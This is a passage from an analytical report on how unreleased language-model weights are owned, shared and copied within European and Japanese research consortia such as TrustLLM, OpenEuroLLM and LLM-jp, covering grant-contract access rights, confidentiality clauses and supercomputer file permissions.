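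The third control is a duty to notify the other partners of a change of ownership. Companies negotiate sales in secret and may be unable to warn them in advance, so a workable clause could require notice as soon as the deal is public and let the partners suspend the company's access to unreleased weights until they have reviewed the deal. In Unbabel's case, such a clause would have let the partners act on 22 August, about two months before the base preview and almost four months before the final release.

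The model card, the launch announcements and the main text of the two technical reports mention none of these controls, but these documents are meant to describe and promote the models. Terms on departing staff and changes of ownership would more likely be in the consortium agreement, and rules on closing accounts in the computing centre's conditions of use. It is unknown whether anyone closed the accounts of Unbabel's former staff, or whether the company told its partners about the sale before announcing it.

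According to the University of Edinburgh, the consortium has 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter, another European supercomputer, to extend EuroLLM to speech, images and video from 2026. The team will need accounts on Jupiter, so it can check who works on the project now and draw up the account list from those people.

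## TrustLLM and the standard contracts of EU research projects

TrustLLM is an EU-funded project (Horizon Europe grant 101135671) to develop open language models, beginning with the Germanic languages. According to Linköping University's *TrustLLM*, the Swedish university coordinates the project, which runs from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2026. The *TrustLLM* page of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) lists partners from Norway, Germany, Sweden, Iceland, Denmark and the Netherlands.

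The exact terms that TrustLLM's partners signed are unknown. But Horizon Europe projects share a model grant agreement, and many base their consortium agreements on a common template. We can use these two texts to work out what a partner could normally demand. We could not do this for the German cooperation agreement behind OpenGPT-X.

### The model and who may have needed it

*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, in the EU's CORDIS database of funded research, says that by the end of April 2025 the project had trained a 7.8-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 17 Germanic language variants. It also says that this model outperformed Llama-2 7B. The project model's 16-bit weights would take up about 16 GB, and a checkpoint from which training could resume would take up roughly 94 to 109 GB. The report gives no dates for the training run and mentions no release, so the length of the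 exposure window is unknown. As with Teuken, a thief would have gained little, because stronger models were already free to download.

AI Sweden, Sweden's national centre for applied AI, describes its role as collecting and processing training data and developing and training the foundation models. We can strongly infer from this that AI Sweden held the weights. We don't know which other partners took part in the training run. *LLM LE1 VT2026 Introduction* (Heintz, 2026), a set of lecture slides by the project's coordinator, lists learning to train large models on EuroHPC machines among the first steps. At least one supercomputing centre therefore probably had checkpoints on its disks.

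Fraunhofer IAIS very likely takes part too. CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe* lists TrustLLM publications by Ali, Fromm and Flores-Herr, who all worked on OpenGPT-X. University of the Faroe Islands staff have a smaller role as external collaborators. They collect Faroese text and advise on the language, and there is no sign that they needed the weights.

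According to Heintz, the project aims to produce at least one model a year, and each passes from pre-training to post-training, evaluation and applications. Any of these later stages could give another partner access to the weights. For example, the project built adapters for Icelandic and Faroese. To make an adapter, a team must load the original model and train a small set of extra weights while leaving the original unchanged. But CORDIS describes the adapters as suitable for existing models as well as TrustLLM's own, so they do not prove that anyone loaded unreleased weights. Nor do the project's applications, which include a medical information chatbot and an Icelandic question-answering tool.

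CORDIS lists four project documents that might settle some of this: a Project Handbook, which outlines roles and procedures, an IPR Management Plan on intellectual property, and two versions of a Data Management Plan. Its descriptions, about a line each, do not mention weights or checkpoints. The full texts could not be opened, so any terms they contain on storage, access, confidentiality and release are unknown here.

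### The two model contracts

The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026) is the template for Horizon Europe grant agreements. This version dates from June 2026, while TrustLLM started in 2023. The template's list of changes since then includes staff costs, financial rules and ethics, but no revision of the main clauses on confidentiality or ownership, so TrustLLM's versions of those clauses are probably close to the current ones. A different EU programme, Digital Europe, funds OpenEuroLLM under its own terms.

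Partners in a Horizon Europe project must also sign a consortium agreement, but the Commission doesn't endorse a particular model, as UCD's *Consortium Agreements for EU Horizon Europe award (DESCA model)* explains. The usual choice is DESCA, a template written by research organisations. *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), by BayFOR, a Bavarian agency that supports applicants for EU funding, calls it the de facto standard. The clauses below come from version 2.0 of DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), which prints the drafters' comments beside the contract text.

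TrustLLM probably used DESCA, though nobody has documented that it did. IP Helpdesk's *Model Consortium Agreement* (2025) describes version 2.0 of DESCA as suitable for research and innovation actions, which is how CORDIS classifies TrustLLM. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026), Fraunhofer and the Helmholtz Association coordinated the group behind the newer version 2.1, so Fraunhofer at least would have known the template well. TrustLLM's partners would have signed a version older than 2.0, and the main change in 2.0 was to add options for lump-sum grants.

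### Who owns a checkpoint

The European Commission's template defines results as any effect of the project, including data, know-how and information in any form, whether or not the law can protect it. The weights in a checkpoint saved near the end of a training run fit that definition, even if it is unclear whether copyright covers them. Results belong to the partner that generates them, not to the funder.

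Two partners own a result jointly if they generated it together and it is impossible to establish what each contributed or to separate the contributions for legal protection. Joint training easily meets this test because each training step can adjust every weight in the model, so nobody could attribute particular weights to one partner.

A partner that cleaned the training text might argue that it also helped to generate the weights. The template does not define "generate", so the partners should agree before training starts on whether such work counts. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because the tuned file contains the work of whoever trained the base model. Ownership of an adapter is simpler, since the adapter can stay in a separate file with its own owner.

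Joint ownership can also lead to parties outside the consortium holding the weights. By default, each joint owner may license the result to third parties if it gives the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. DESCA offers two options. The first keeps the notice and compensation but lets each owner use the result freely for non-commercial research and teaching. The second lets each owner exploit and license the result without the others' consent and without paying them. One of two joint owners could then license unreleased weights to a customer over the other's objection, unless the two had agreed otherwise.

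Partners have to list the owners of their results in the final periodic report. TrustLLM's project period ends on 31 October 2026, so its final report should contain such a list. The list would show who owns the model, but not who has copies of it.

### Which partners can ask for the weights

Partners that do not own the checkpoint may still have access rights, the strongest of which is for work inside the project. Under the European Commission's template, partners must give one another free access to results they need for their own tasks.

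DESCA defines "needed" broadly for this purpose. A partner qualifies if, without access, its task would be impossible, be significantly delayed, or require significant extra money or staff. A team that has to fine-tune the model clearly qualifies. An evaluation team that would otherwise have to train a comparable model itself probably does too. The drafters write that they kept the test very open to make project work as uncomplicated as possible.

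The test for later exploitation is stricter. Exploitation includes commercial products and further research outside the project, and a partner counts as needing access only if it would be technically or legally impossible to exploit its own results without it. A company that could use Llama instead would struggle to meet this test. The owner can ask for fair and reasonable terms, which may include payment, though DESCA has an option that makes access free. Partners can request access for up to a year after the project ends, which for TrustLLM would normally mean until 31 October 2027.

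DESCA's paid option also gives partners free access for internal research and teaching. Partners probably have to show that they need this access, because another clause requires that of anyone requesting access. But the sentence granting it does not repeat the word "needed", so a university might claim that curiosity is enough.

In all these cases the partner has to request access in writing, and the owner may set conditions on use and confidentiality. Access rights normally exclude the right to sublicense, so a partner can't pass the model on to its customers.

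The template defines access rights as rights to *use* a result, which is narrower than a right to receive a file. The owner might offer to run the model and answer a partner's queries over a network. If the partner only has to build a chatbot, and it works just as well that way, the partner would struggle to show that it needs the weights, whereas a partner that has to fine-tune the model could show this easily. This reading seems sound, but a partner could dispute it, so a consortium would be safer writing it into its agreement.

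Partners that received EU funding must also give EU institutions free access to results for developing and monitoring policy, limited to non-commercial and non-competitive use. Almost any count of entitled parties therefore omits at least the Commission, although nothing suggests that it has asked for TrustLLM's weights.

These rules also matter for Teuken, because Ali and colleagues acknowledged TrustLLM funding for their work on it. If that money paid for some of the training, the weights may partly be a TrustLLM result, and TrustLLM partners who needed them for a project task could have requested them. If it paid only for evaluation, the test results would belong to TrustLLM, but not the weights. Checkpoints from before TrustLLM began might count as background, the template's term for what partners bring to a project, but under DESCA only if the partners had listed them. The ten OpenGPT-X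 partners may therefore not have been the only ones entitled to the weights.

### Affiliates and changes of ownership

Companies in the same group as a partner can also request access. Under the European Commission's template, such an affiliate must be established in the EU or a country associated with Horizon Europe, and must need the result to exploit what the partner in its group produced. This right does not cover access for tasks within the project, and partners can agree in writing to remove it.

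DESCA also requires the affiliate to have a written agreement with the owner and to take on the same confidentiality duties as a partner. The owner may refuse if access would harm its legitimate interests, and the right ends when the affiliate leaves the group. Partners can also grant the right only to affiliates named in an attachment. The drafters warn that some industrial groups have hundreds of companies and change their structure often, so a general description may be more realistic than a list. For weights, a short list would be better, because nobody can estimate how many organisations might request a file if the contract covers an unnamed group of hundreds.

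Under the default rule, TransPerfect, which bought Unbabel, would not qualify for access to the weights as an affiliate because it is based in New York. A European subsidiary of TransPerfect might qualify if it needed the weights to exploit Unbabel's results. This assumes that Unbabel had signed a grant agreement on the standard terms, which is unknown.

The standard terms would also have required Unbabel to report the sale. A partner must immediately tell the funder and the other partners about a change in its ownership likely to affect the project or the EU's financial interests. But the partners' own agreement would still have to include the right to suspend access that was suggested for EuroLLM.

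The number of parties with rights to a consortium's results may not fall when a partner leaves. Under DESCA, a partner that leaves with the others' consent keeps its rights to results developed up to the date it leaves. A partner that the consortium expels for breaking the agreement loses its rights as soon as it receives formal notice. A new partner can request earlier results only on the terms that apply to background.

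### Whether a checkpoint is software

DESCA has a separate clause for software, which it defines as sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. A weights file contains numbers, and the instructions for using them are in a separate program, so weights probably do not meet this definition. However, a lawyer could argue that a trained model and its program form a single product.

If the weights were software, the standard clause would change little. The ordinary access rights would still apply, but the recipient could not insist on a particular format. An owner could hand over a checkpoint as the training program saved it and leave the recipient to convert it.

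An optional module for software-heavy projects would matter more. It distinguishes source code, which people can read and edit, from object code, which machines run. Access normally covers object code, and partners get source code only if they can show that they could not do their work or exploit their results without it. Weights fit neither category well, because people cannot read them but can modify them by further training.

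If weights were treated as object code, a partner exploiting the model could make only an agreed number of copies, a useful limit that the main text lacks. But the same clause would let the partner distribute those copies to customers as part of its products, which could create far more holders than the limit prevents. A consortium that adopts this module should state whether it applies to weights.

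### A hypothetical consortium of ten

Suppose partners A and B train a model together at a computing centre outside the consortium. C has to fine-tune it, D to evaluate it, and E to build a chatbot with it. C and E each have one European affiliate. The other five partners, F to J, collect text or run workshops. The contracts follow the templates, and C, D and E can each show that they need the model for their tasks.

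| Organisations | Number | Owners | Entitled parties | Likely holders before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D and E | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Affiliates of C and E | 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| F to J | 5 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| Computing centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 2 | 5 to 12 | 4 to 6 |

The ranges for entitled parties depend on exploitation. F, for example, would gain a right to the weights only if it had a result that it could not exploit without them. EU institutions would add to these totals. The range for holders depends on whether D and E send queries to a copy that A runs or each download the file.

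C's tuned version would be a new result with its own set of owners, probably including C. If A and B wanted to train it further, they would in turn need access to it.

If we again assume an invented 1% yearly risk of theft per holder, independent of the others, four holders would face a 3.9% chance of at least one theft in a year, and six would face 5.9%. If all twelve entitled parties took a copy, there would be thirteen holders including the centre, and the chance would be 12.2%. A consortium that gave everyone the file because everyone might be entitled to it would therefore face roughly three times the risk of the more careful arrangement with four holders.

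### Do the contracts multiply access?

One could read these clauses as a system for spreading unreleased weights, because they give free access for project work, apply a generous test of need and extend some rights to affiliates. In the example, two owners can lead to twelve parties with access rights.

But a party entitled to the weights has no copy until someone gives it one, and the wider rights are unlikely to matter before release. F to J and the affiliates could request the weights only for exploitation, which tends to come late in a project or after it ends. If the model is public by then, they can download it like anyone else. The wider rights matter much more when a consortium withholds a model, as OpenGPT-X did with Teuken's first base model.

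Partners can also agree on stricter terms, but a consortium agreement must not contradict the grant agreement, so it could not simply abolish free access to results that partners need for their tasks. It could exclude affiliates, set a shorter deadline for exploitation requests or specify that query access is enough for certain tasks. Individual partners can also waive their access rights in writing.

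The division of work probably affects the number of holders more than any of these clauses does. If the project plan gives fine-tuning to four partners, all four will need the weights, and the contract will oblige the owner to provide them. Giving the same work to one partner would remove three likely holders without changing the access rules.

### Notice before release

The contracts also affect how long the weights stay unreleased. The European Commission's template requires partners to publish their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security and other legitimate interests. This requirement favours a short exposure window and would make it hard to withhold a model without giving a reason.

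But a partner must first notify the others. The template sets 15 days' notice unless the partners agree otherwise, and DESCA extends this to 45. Another partner can object within 30 days of the notice, for instance because the release would reveal its confidential information, and can ask for a delay of up to 90 days from its objection. The release of a finished model could therefore be delayed until about 120 days after notice, or longer if the partners still haven't resolved a justified objection.

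Partners can avoid much of this delay by giving notice before training ends. They would have to describe the planned release well enough for the other partners to judge it, but the weights need not be final. It is unknown how TrustLLM handled notice for its 7.8-billion-parameter model.

### What confidentiality requires

An unpublished result is not automatically confidential under either template. DESCA protects information that one partner discloses to another if the discloser marks it "confidential" or "sensitive" at the time. The grant agreement similarly covers material that someone has identified in writing as sensitive. If A sends C an unlabelled checkpoint, DESCA's confidentiality clause may not apply to it. To avoid this, A could put the label on the download page, in the transfer message and in a notice stored beside the file.

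If A and B jointly own a checkpoint because they produced it together on the same machine, neither has clearly disclosed it to the other, so it is doubtful whether the clause restricts what B does with it. They should cover this in the joint ownership agreement that the grant agreement requires them to sign.

Once the clause applies, the recipient may use the weights only for the purpose for which it received them and needs the owner's written consent to pass them on, including to subcontractors and affiliates. It is less clear whether storing the weights at a computing centre whose administrators can read them counts as passing them on, but getting consent in advance would remove the doubt.

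The recipient may share the weights within its own organisation only with people who need them. It must bind its employees to confidentiality, as far as the law allows, even after they leave. This would cover a researcher who moves to another company, as several EuroLLM authors did. The owner can demand that the recipient return or destroy its copies, but the recipient need only delete machine-readable files as far as practically possible, so some backups may survive.

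These duties last for five years after the funder's final payment. If TrustLLM used the standard period and received its final payment in mid-2027, they would end in mid-2032, or earlier for a model that the consortium published. If the consortium withheld a model, the exposure window would outlast the duties, so the partners would need a longer term.

A partner that breaks these rules may have to pay damages. DESCA normally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when a partner breaches confidentiality, because the drafters expect the damage from such breaches to be almost always indirect. It caps a partner's total liability at once or twice its share of the project's costs, unless the partner acted wilfully or with gross negligence. The funder can also reduce the grant if a partner fails to protect sensitive information.

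### Legal duties and technical controls

A partner can meet its duty of confidentiality without installing any control designed for weights. If someone at that partner copies the checkpoint to a personal laptop, the partner has broken the duty. The contract then gives the owner a claim against the partner, but it doesn't prevent the copying.

DESCA requires each recipient to take the same care with confidential information as it takes with its own, and at least "reasonable care". It does not define this standard of care in technical terms. The table lists some of the duties with suggested controls that would help a partner meet them. The controls do not appear in the template.

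| Duty under DESCA | Control that would support it |
|---|---|
| Share only with people who need the information | A named access list that each partner confirms every quarter |
| Return or destroy copies on request | An inventory of copies and a log of transfers |
| Report misuse promptly after discovering it | Download logs and alerts that somebody checks |
| Use the information only for the agreed purpose | Query access where the task does not require the file |

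Without logs, the duty to report misuse is especially weak, because it begins when the recipient becomes aware of the misuse, and a partner that does not monitor its files may never find out.

The European Commission's template has stricter rules for two categories of information. The funder can impose additional requirements on information with a security recommendation, including written approval before disclosure. EU classified information has its own detailed handling rules. There is no sign that either category applied to TrustLLM, and an open language model would be unlikely to fall into either.

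For ordinary projects, the data management plan is the most natural place for technical controls. The grant agreement requires a plan for the digital research data that a project generates, and it defines data management to include storage and security. Partners must also use the plan to justify keeping any data closed. Weights could reasonably fall under these rules, though the template does not mention them. CORDIS describes TrustLLM's two plans as covering open-source and open-access publishing, but it is unknown whether either plan specified who could read a checkpoint before release.

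## OpenEuroLLM: twenty partners and several supercomputers

OpenEuroLLM is a project to build open language models for all the official EU languages and several others. Its 20 partners are research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the budget at €37.4 million, part of which comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme under grant 101195233. The project began in February 2025 and should deliver its final models by the end of January 2028.

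According to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The partners divide the work into packages. The University of Oslo and the company Prompsit jointly run the training data package, and other packages cover model training and evaluation. An outside board of open-source developers, legal experts and others advises on strategy, which should not require access to unreleased weights.

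Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, told a meeting of European research-computing bodies that five supercomputing centres are partners in the project. The Barcelona centre where EuroLLM was trained did not appear on EuroLLM's partner lists. In OpenEuroLLM, a partner centre can also run the disks that hold the checkpoints, so the consortium agreement could place duties directly on the organisation that employs the disks' administrators.

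### What is public and what is not

The first official model, Prelude, is a base model with 9.1 billion parameters. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates its announcement to 2 December 2026. The team trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer hosted by the Italian centre Cineca.

OpenEuroLLM posted intermediate checkpoints on Hugging Face while training was still under way. Each was a complete 18.19 GB model that anyone could download and run. The training program saved its state every 2,400 steps in a run of 1,192,093 steps, or about 496 times. It is unclear whether the team published all of these checkpoints.

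| Weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prelude, final base model | Public |
| Prelude, from before and after the last training phase | Public |
| Prelude, intermediate checkpoints | Public, but possibly not every save |
| Prelude, resumable checkpoints with optimizer data | No public copy announced |
| Prelude, instruction-tuned version | Unreleased, promised within weeks |
| 32-billion-parameter model | Training started, no weights linked |
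| 38 single-language models of 2.15 billion parameters | Public since July 2025, with checkpoints |
| Two 9-billion-parameter data-mix experiments | Public |
| 2-billion-parameter data-mix models trained on 4 trillion tokens | Trained by March 2026, release unclear |

The entries for Prelude come mainly from OpenEuroLLM's launch announcement, *Prelude 9B*. A separate OpenEuroLLM project page with the same title describes the 32-billion-parameter model as "in its opening bars". That model's 16-bit weights would take up about 64 GB.

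Publishing during training shortens an intermediate checkpoint's exposure window to the time needed to convert and upload it. That time is unknown for Prelude. The window was probably longer for the best version. In the last fifth of the run, the team gradually lowered the learning rate, which usually improves a model noticeably. When the Hugging Face description was written, every published checkpoint came from before that phase. The team also extended the amount of text the model can handle from 4,096 tokens to about 256,000. If it published the improved weights only at the launch, they were unreleased for at least as long as that extension took.

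Early publication also has a drawback. If a team discovers a harmful ability late in training, it can't recall a checkpoint from a day earlier that strangers have already downloaded, even if it withholds the final model. This matters little for a model like Prelude, but a consortium training a much stronger one might want to test it before deciding whether to release it, and would need to control the checkpoints until then.

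*Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) lists pre-trained models "along with intermediate checkpoints" among the planned releases. The 32-billion-parameter model's weights should therefore remain unreleased for only a limited time, but the plan does not specify when during training the checkpoints will be released. *OELLM's Deliverables*, published by OpenEuroLLM, gives 31 July 2026 for the first models and 31 January 2028 for the final ones. The finished Prelude came four months after the first date, although some of its checkpoints may have been public by then.

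### What several machines change

In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced more than 10 million GPU hours on four supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. It had previously used smaller allocations on LUMI and Leonardo. The project wants to avoid depending on one machine, and during its first year it built software for distributed training and for evaluating models on different clusters.

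The project has an allocation on four machines, but each model is not necessarily stored on all of them. Prelude's training, for example, is documented only on Leonardo. A second centre gets a copy if a team there continues the training, tunes the model or tests it locally. If the project ever split one run between two centres, each would normally need a full set of weights, because the usual method gives each site its own working copy and regularly combines the updates.

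Cineca must have stored Prelude's unreleased checkpoints. Some of the people who ran the training could also read them, but the announcements do not name their employers. The Tübingen institute works on both pre-training and post-training, so it probably holds some unreleased weights, though not necessarily Prelude's. The total number of holders is unknown.

### A checkpoint's journey between two centres

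Suppose a team at one centre finishes a checkpoint and a team at another wants to tune it. The general mechanics below apply to most shared supercomputers, which run Linux, but the evidence on what OpenEuroLLM did at each step is uneven.

The checkpoint starts in the directory of a compute project, like the one OpenGPT-X had at Jülich. Users charge their jobs to the project, so a sample LUMI script in ENCCS's *Cheatsheet for EuroHPC machines* (2025) names a project account before it requests a GPU. A consortium with time on four machines therefore has at least four projects, each with its own directory and members. Someone with an account on LUMI does not automatically have one on Leonardo.

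Linux then controls who can read the file through separate permissions for the file's owner, a group and everyone else on the machine. The group usually corresponds to the project. If the group has read permission on the file and can enter the folders above it, every project member can copy the weights, including people who joined only to process text. Limiting access to a smaller group of people who need the checkpoint would prevent this.

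OpenEuroLLM has published a setup script, *clusterenv*, that gives users the same folder layout on LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and Juwels, an older machine at Jülich. It gives each user a separate folder for evaluation results, but labels the folders for pre-training and post-training checkpoints "Shared across users". These labels are the most direct evidence of how OpenEuroLLM intended to handle unreleased weights, and they suggest broad access within each project. But the script sets only folder names, not permissions, so an administrator could have restricted the shared folders to a smaller group. There is also no record of which checkpoints the teams kept there.

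On European research machines, the principal investigator, the researcher responsible for an allocation, typically decides who joins the project. As with EuroLLM, news of a departure may not reach the person who controls access, and with several allocations a leaver's access ends only when somebody has updated every membership list. For OpenEuroLLM's shared training datasets on LUMI, *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025) reports that the University of Oslo has principal investigator status for the whole project. It is unknown who has that role for the model-training allocations, or how often they review their lists.

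The team can now copy the file, which takes only minutes for a model of Prelude's size. The file's permissions do not carry over exactly, because the second centre has its own groups. A checkpoint that one group could read in Italy may be readable in Finland by a group with different members.

Oepen and colleagues planned to copy datasets automatically from LUMI to the other machines with two standard Linux tools: *rsync*, which copies new or changed files, and *cron*, which runs commands on a schedule. This works well for datasets that the project wants everyone to have. Applying the same method to checkpoints would create copies without anyone deciding on each one. By default, *rsync* also keeps the destination copy after someone deletes the original. There is no evidence that OpenEuroLLM copied weights this way.

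Every user of the machine can read the datasets by design, including those outside the project, so a checkpoint saved there by mistake would be open to all of them. Oepen and colleagues mention that extra layers could restrict a resource to one project across several machines. They did not need such layers for open datasets, but proposed exploring them for the next generation of European AI centres. This suggests that no ready-made system of this kind was in use in mid-2025, so a consortium would have had to set up matching restrictions at each centre by hand.

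Evaluation can create further copies. OpenEuroLLM has a tool, *oellm-cli*, that downloads a model into a local cache before testing it, because the machines that run the jobs typically have no internet connection. The instructions for LUMI use one cache for the project, while an example from Leonardo uses one person's folder. The layout in *clusterenv* also gives each user a separate cache, so four people who test the same model could leave four copies. The tool can also run on JURECA at Jülich and on the Dutch machine Snellius, neither of which is in the December 2025 allocation.

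The missing internet connection also adds modest security, since a job cannot send weights directly to an outside server. A user could still copy them through a login machine.

Backups are harder to trace. Centres often back up small home directories but not the large, fast storage where training jobs write, because backing that up would cost too much. If a checkpoint is in a backed-up area, a copy can survive after the user deletes the original, and the user may need the centre's staff to remove it. It is unknown whether OpenEuroLLM's checkpoints were in backed-up storage.

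When an allocation ends, users can no longer run jobs under it, but their files remain for a grace period. Each centre sets its own grace period and deletion rules, so copies of one checkpoint can disappear on different dates. Moving a file to a new project restarts the countdown to deletion. In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI for one year, which has now passed. There is no public record of what happened to unreleased checkpoints from that allocation. Oepen and colleagues proposed removing old versions of datasets after perhaps three to six months, but the project has published no similar rule for weights.

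### A count for two centres and three teams

A hypothetical checkpoint shows how these steps add up. Three teams of four people, each team with a different employer, work on it. The training team works at the first centre, and the tuning and evaluation teams work at the second. The first centre's project has 20 members and the second's has 16. Six people belong to both projects but to none of the teams. Five administrators at each centre can read everything.

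In the first arrangement, every project member can read the checkpoint folders. The first centre has a resumable checkpoint and a converted one. The second has the transferred file, a backup of it and a cached copy for each of the four evaluators. The project members outside the three teams work for four other partners.

In the second arrangement, only the team or teams at each centre can read the folders. The evaluators use the transferred file directly, and the centre does not back it up.

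| | All project members can read | Only the teams can read |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 8 | 3 |
| User accounts with access | 36 | 12 |
| Account holders | 30 | 12 |
| Administrators | 10 | 10 |
| Holders, including both centres | 9 | 5 |

Changing a few permissions and one cache setting removes access to the weights for 18 account holders and four organisations that don't need them. The same number of administrators still have access. To reduce that number, the consortium would have to keep the checkpoint at one centre or encrypt it, and encryption protects the weights only until a job decrypts them.

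### What the Digital Europe grant would need to say

Digital Europe is separate from Horizon Europe, so the access rights that probably apply in TrustLLM do not automatically apply to OpenEuroLLM. The terms of OpenEuroLLM's grant and consortium agreements are unknown, including who owns a jointly trained checkpoint and which partners can demand it. National grants may add conditions. Hajič's slides list EU co-funding rates of 25% and 50%, and list a Czech ministry programme and other national agencies as sources of part of the rest.

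According to Ramírez Sánchez, partners must give one another 30 days' notice before publishing, to avoid conflicts over intellectual property or confidentiality. The rule appears in a passage about papers and other publications, so it may not cover weights. If it does, the partners probably agreed in advance to the stream of Prelude checkpoints, since waiting 30 days for each one would have held up the stream.

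Even if the grant has terms on ownership and confidentiality like those in the Horizon Europe template, they would not specify which of 16 accounts an administrator in Finland should allow to open a file. To protect weights across several centres, the conditions would have to cover checkpoints from the moment the training program saves them and name one person who approves transfers. They would also have to require the receiving centre to restrict access to the file before it arrives, and set a deletion date for each copy, independent of when the allocation ends.

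A label alone would not restrict access. The project's communication strategy is classified as "Sensitive" on its title page, yet anyone can download it from the project's public website. The partners may well have decided to publish it, and the contents are harmless.

The project's list of deliverables includes no security plan or data management plan. Either could exist as an internal document, so this is weak evidence about the controls in place.

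Digital Europe also allows the EU, for security reasons, to exclude organisations controlled from outside the Union from some calls or to set conditions on their participation. These rules apply to an organisation as a whole, based on who owns it. They don't determine which employees get accounts, where they log in from or what they can copy. A European-owned partner could give a checkpoint to a contractor on another continent and still be eligible. The rules could also exclude a foreign-owned partner that would work only on text and never have access to a checkpoint.

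AMD Silo AI illustrates why a company's eligibility to take part and its access to the weights are separate questions. The company, which the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, co-leads OpenEuroLLM. Its participation shows that the funder accepted it, whatever conditions the call imposed. Nobody has published the user accounts and permissions that determined whether its staff, or anyone at AMD, could read Prelude's weights before release.

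### MultiSynt: sharing data with EuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM have worked together since 2025 on MultiSynt, a project to produce synthetic training text, which existing language models write, rewrite or translate. Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) announced a joint award of 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo to cover 40 languages. If cooperation between consortia tends to spread unreleased weights, MultiSynt is a good place to look for evidence of it.

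The documented exchange between the two consortia is of data. Prelude's listed training text sources include a MultiSynt dataset, so the joint work reached OpenEuroLLM's main model. No public account mentions either consortium giving the other an unreleased checkpoint. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* describes a second allocation on MareNostrum 5 from December 2025 and separates the data work from the large-scale model training that the applicants requested elsewhere. The principal investigator works for the German company ellamind.

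MultiSynt trained its own small models to test whether the synthetic text helped, and another model to rate the quality of documents. The joint allocation suggests that people from both consortia may have been able to read those weights in a shared project directory. This would not have given them access to Prelude unless they also belonged to the project that trained it or its files were open to other users.

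Partners can share weights when they produce a model together. OpenEuroLLM and HPLT, another European language-technology project, jointly released the 38 single-language models in the table above. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025), the models were trained on LUMI, and checkpoints were published for every 1,000 steps. People from both projects may have had access before release, but the announcement does not describe how they divided the work.

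## LLM-jp: an open-membership consortium of more than 2,600 people

LLM-jp builds language models that are strong in Japanese and publishes them with their training data and software. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo hosts it. Unlike the European projects, it has no fixed list of funded partners. Researchers and company teams apply to join, and by 2026 more than 2,600 people had joined.

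Most of LLM-jp's members have no need for a model's weights. Judging by the tasks that named contributors performed, probably only tens of people could read unreleased weights, at least up to mid-2024. The machines used for most of the models are documented, as is the handover of checkpoints between working groups. It is unknown who had accounts on those machines, and the terms of those accounts are mostly unknown.

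### From 30 researchers to 304 listed institutions

LLM-jp began in May 2023 with 30 volunteers from natural language processing, according to Kurohashi (2025), who founded the consortium and directs NII. It passed 1,500 participants in June 2024 and had over 1,700 by 17 September, according to NII's press release *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters*. Kurohashi put the number at 2,500 in slides from November 2025.

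NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* gives over 2,600 members on 31 March 2026, while NII's leaflet *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発* gives over 2,700 on 1 April. Rounding may explain the gap. The difference doesn't matter in a leaflet, but a list of people with access to the weights would have to be exact.

LLM-jp's *メンバー*, the membership page, lists the institutions that participants come from.

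| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Inter-university research institutes | 3 |
| Universities | 58, with Chiba University listed twice |
| Public research bodies | 6 |
| Companies | 220 |
| Non-profits, government bodies, volunteer groups and others | 17 |
| Total | 304 |

The two foreign universities are Taipei Medical University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The public research bodies include Romania's Institute of Space Science. The companies include Microsoft and the Japanese arms of Alibaba Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle, as well as the chip companies Nvidia, Intel, Cerebras and SambaNova. The last category includes Japan's AI Safety Institute and the education and economy ministries, which have both funded LLM-jp's computing.

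Some of the companies compete with LLM-jp. ELYZA and Stability AI Japan are on the list, and the project's 2024 paper, *LLM-jp*, compares models from ELYZA and Stability AI with LLM-jp's own.

An entry on this list shows that researchers from the institution take part, but not that the institution has signed anything, so the 304 entries are not partners in the sense of a European grant. The contracts that NII mentions concern data. For example, the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics supplied a web corpus under a joint research agreement. It is unknown whether any contract gives participating institutions a right to unreleased weights. NII's licence for its largest published model names only NII as the provider, which suggests that no one outside NII may have such a right.

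Counting every listed institution as a holder would badly overstate the risk. At the invented 1% yearly risk per holder used earlier, 304 independent holders would together face a 95% chance of at least one theft in a year.

### Admission through representatives

According to LLM-jp's joining instructions, each university laboratory or company team forms a group with one representative, such as the head of the laboratory, who manages the members' participation. On the application form, *LLM 勉強会参加申請フォーム*, applicants state why they want to join and what they could contribute. They must use an e-mail address from their institution, and students need their supervisor's permission.

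Colleagues who want to join later ask an existing member from their institution, instead of using the form, for an invitation to Slack, the messaging service where LLM-jp does most of its work. NII therefore checks an organisation's first applicant but may never review later ones. The instructions are also somewhat unclear about who is responsible, because they put the representative in charge of invitations but tell newcomers to ask any existing member from their institution.

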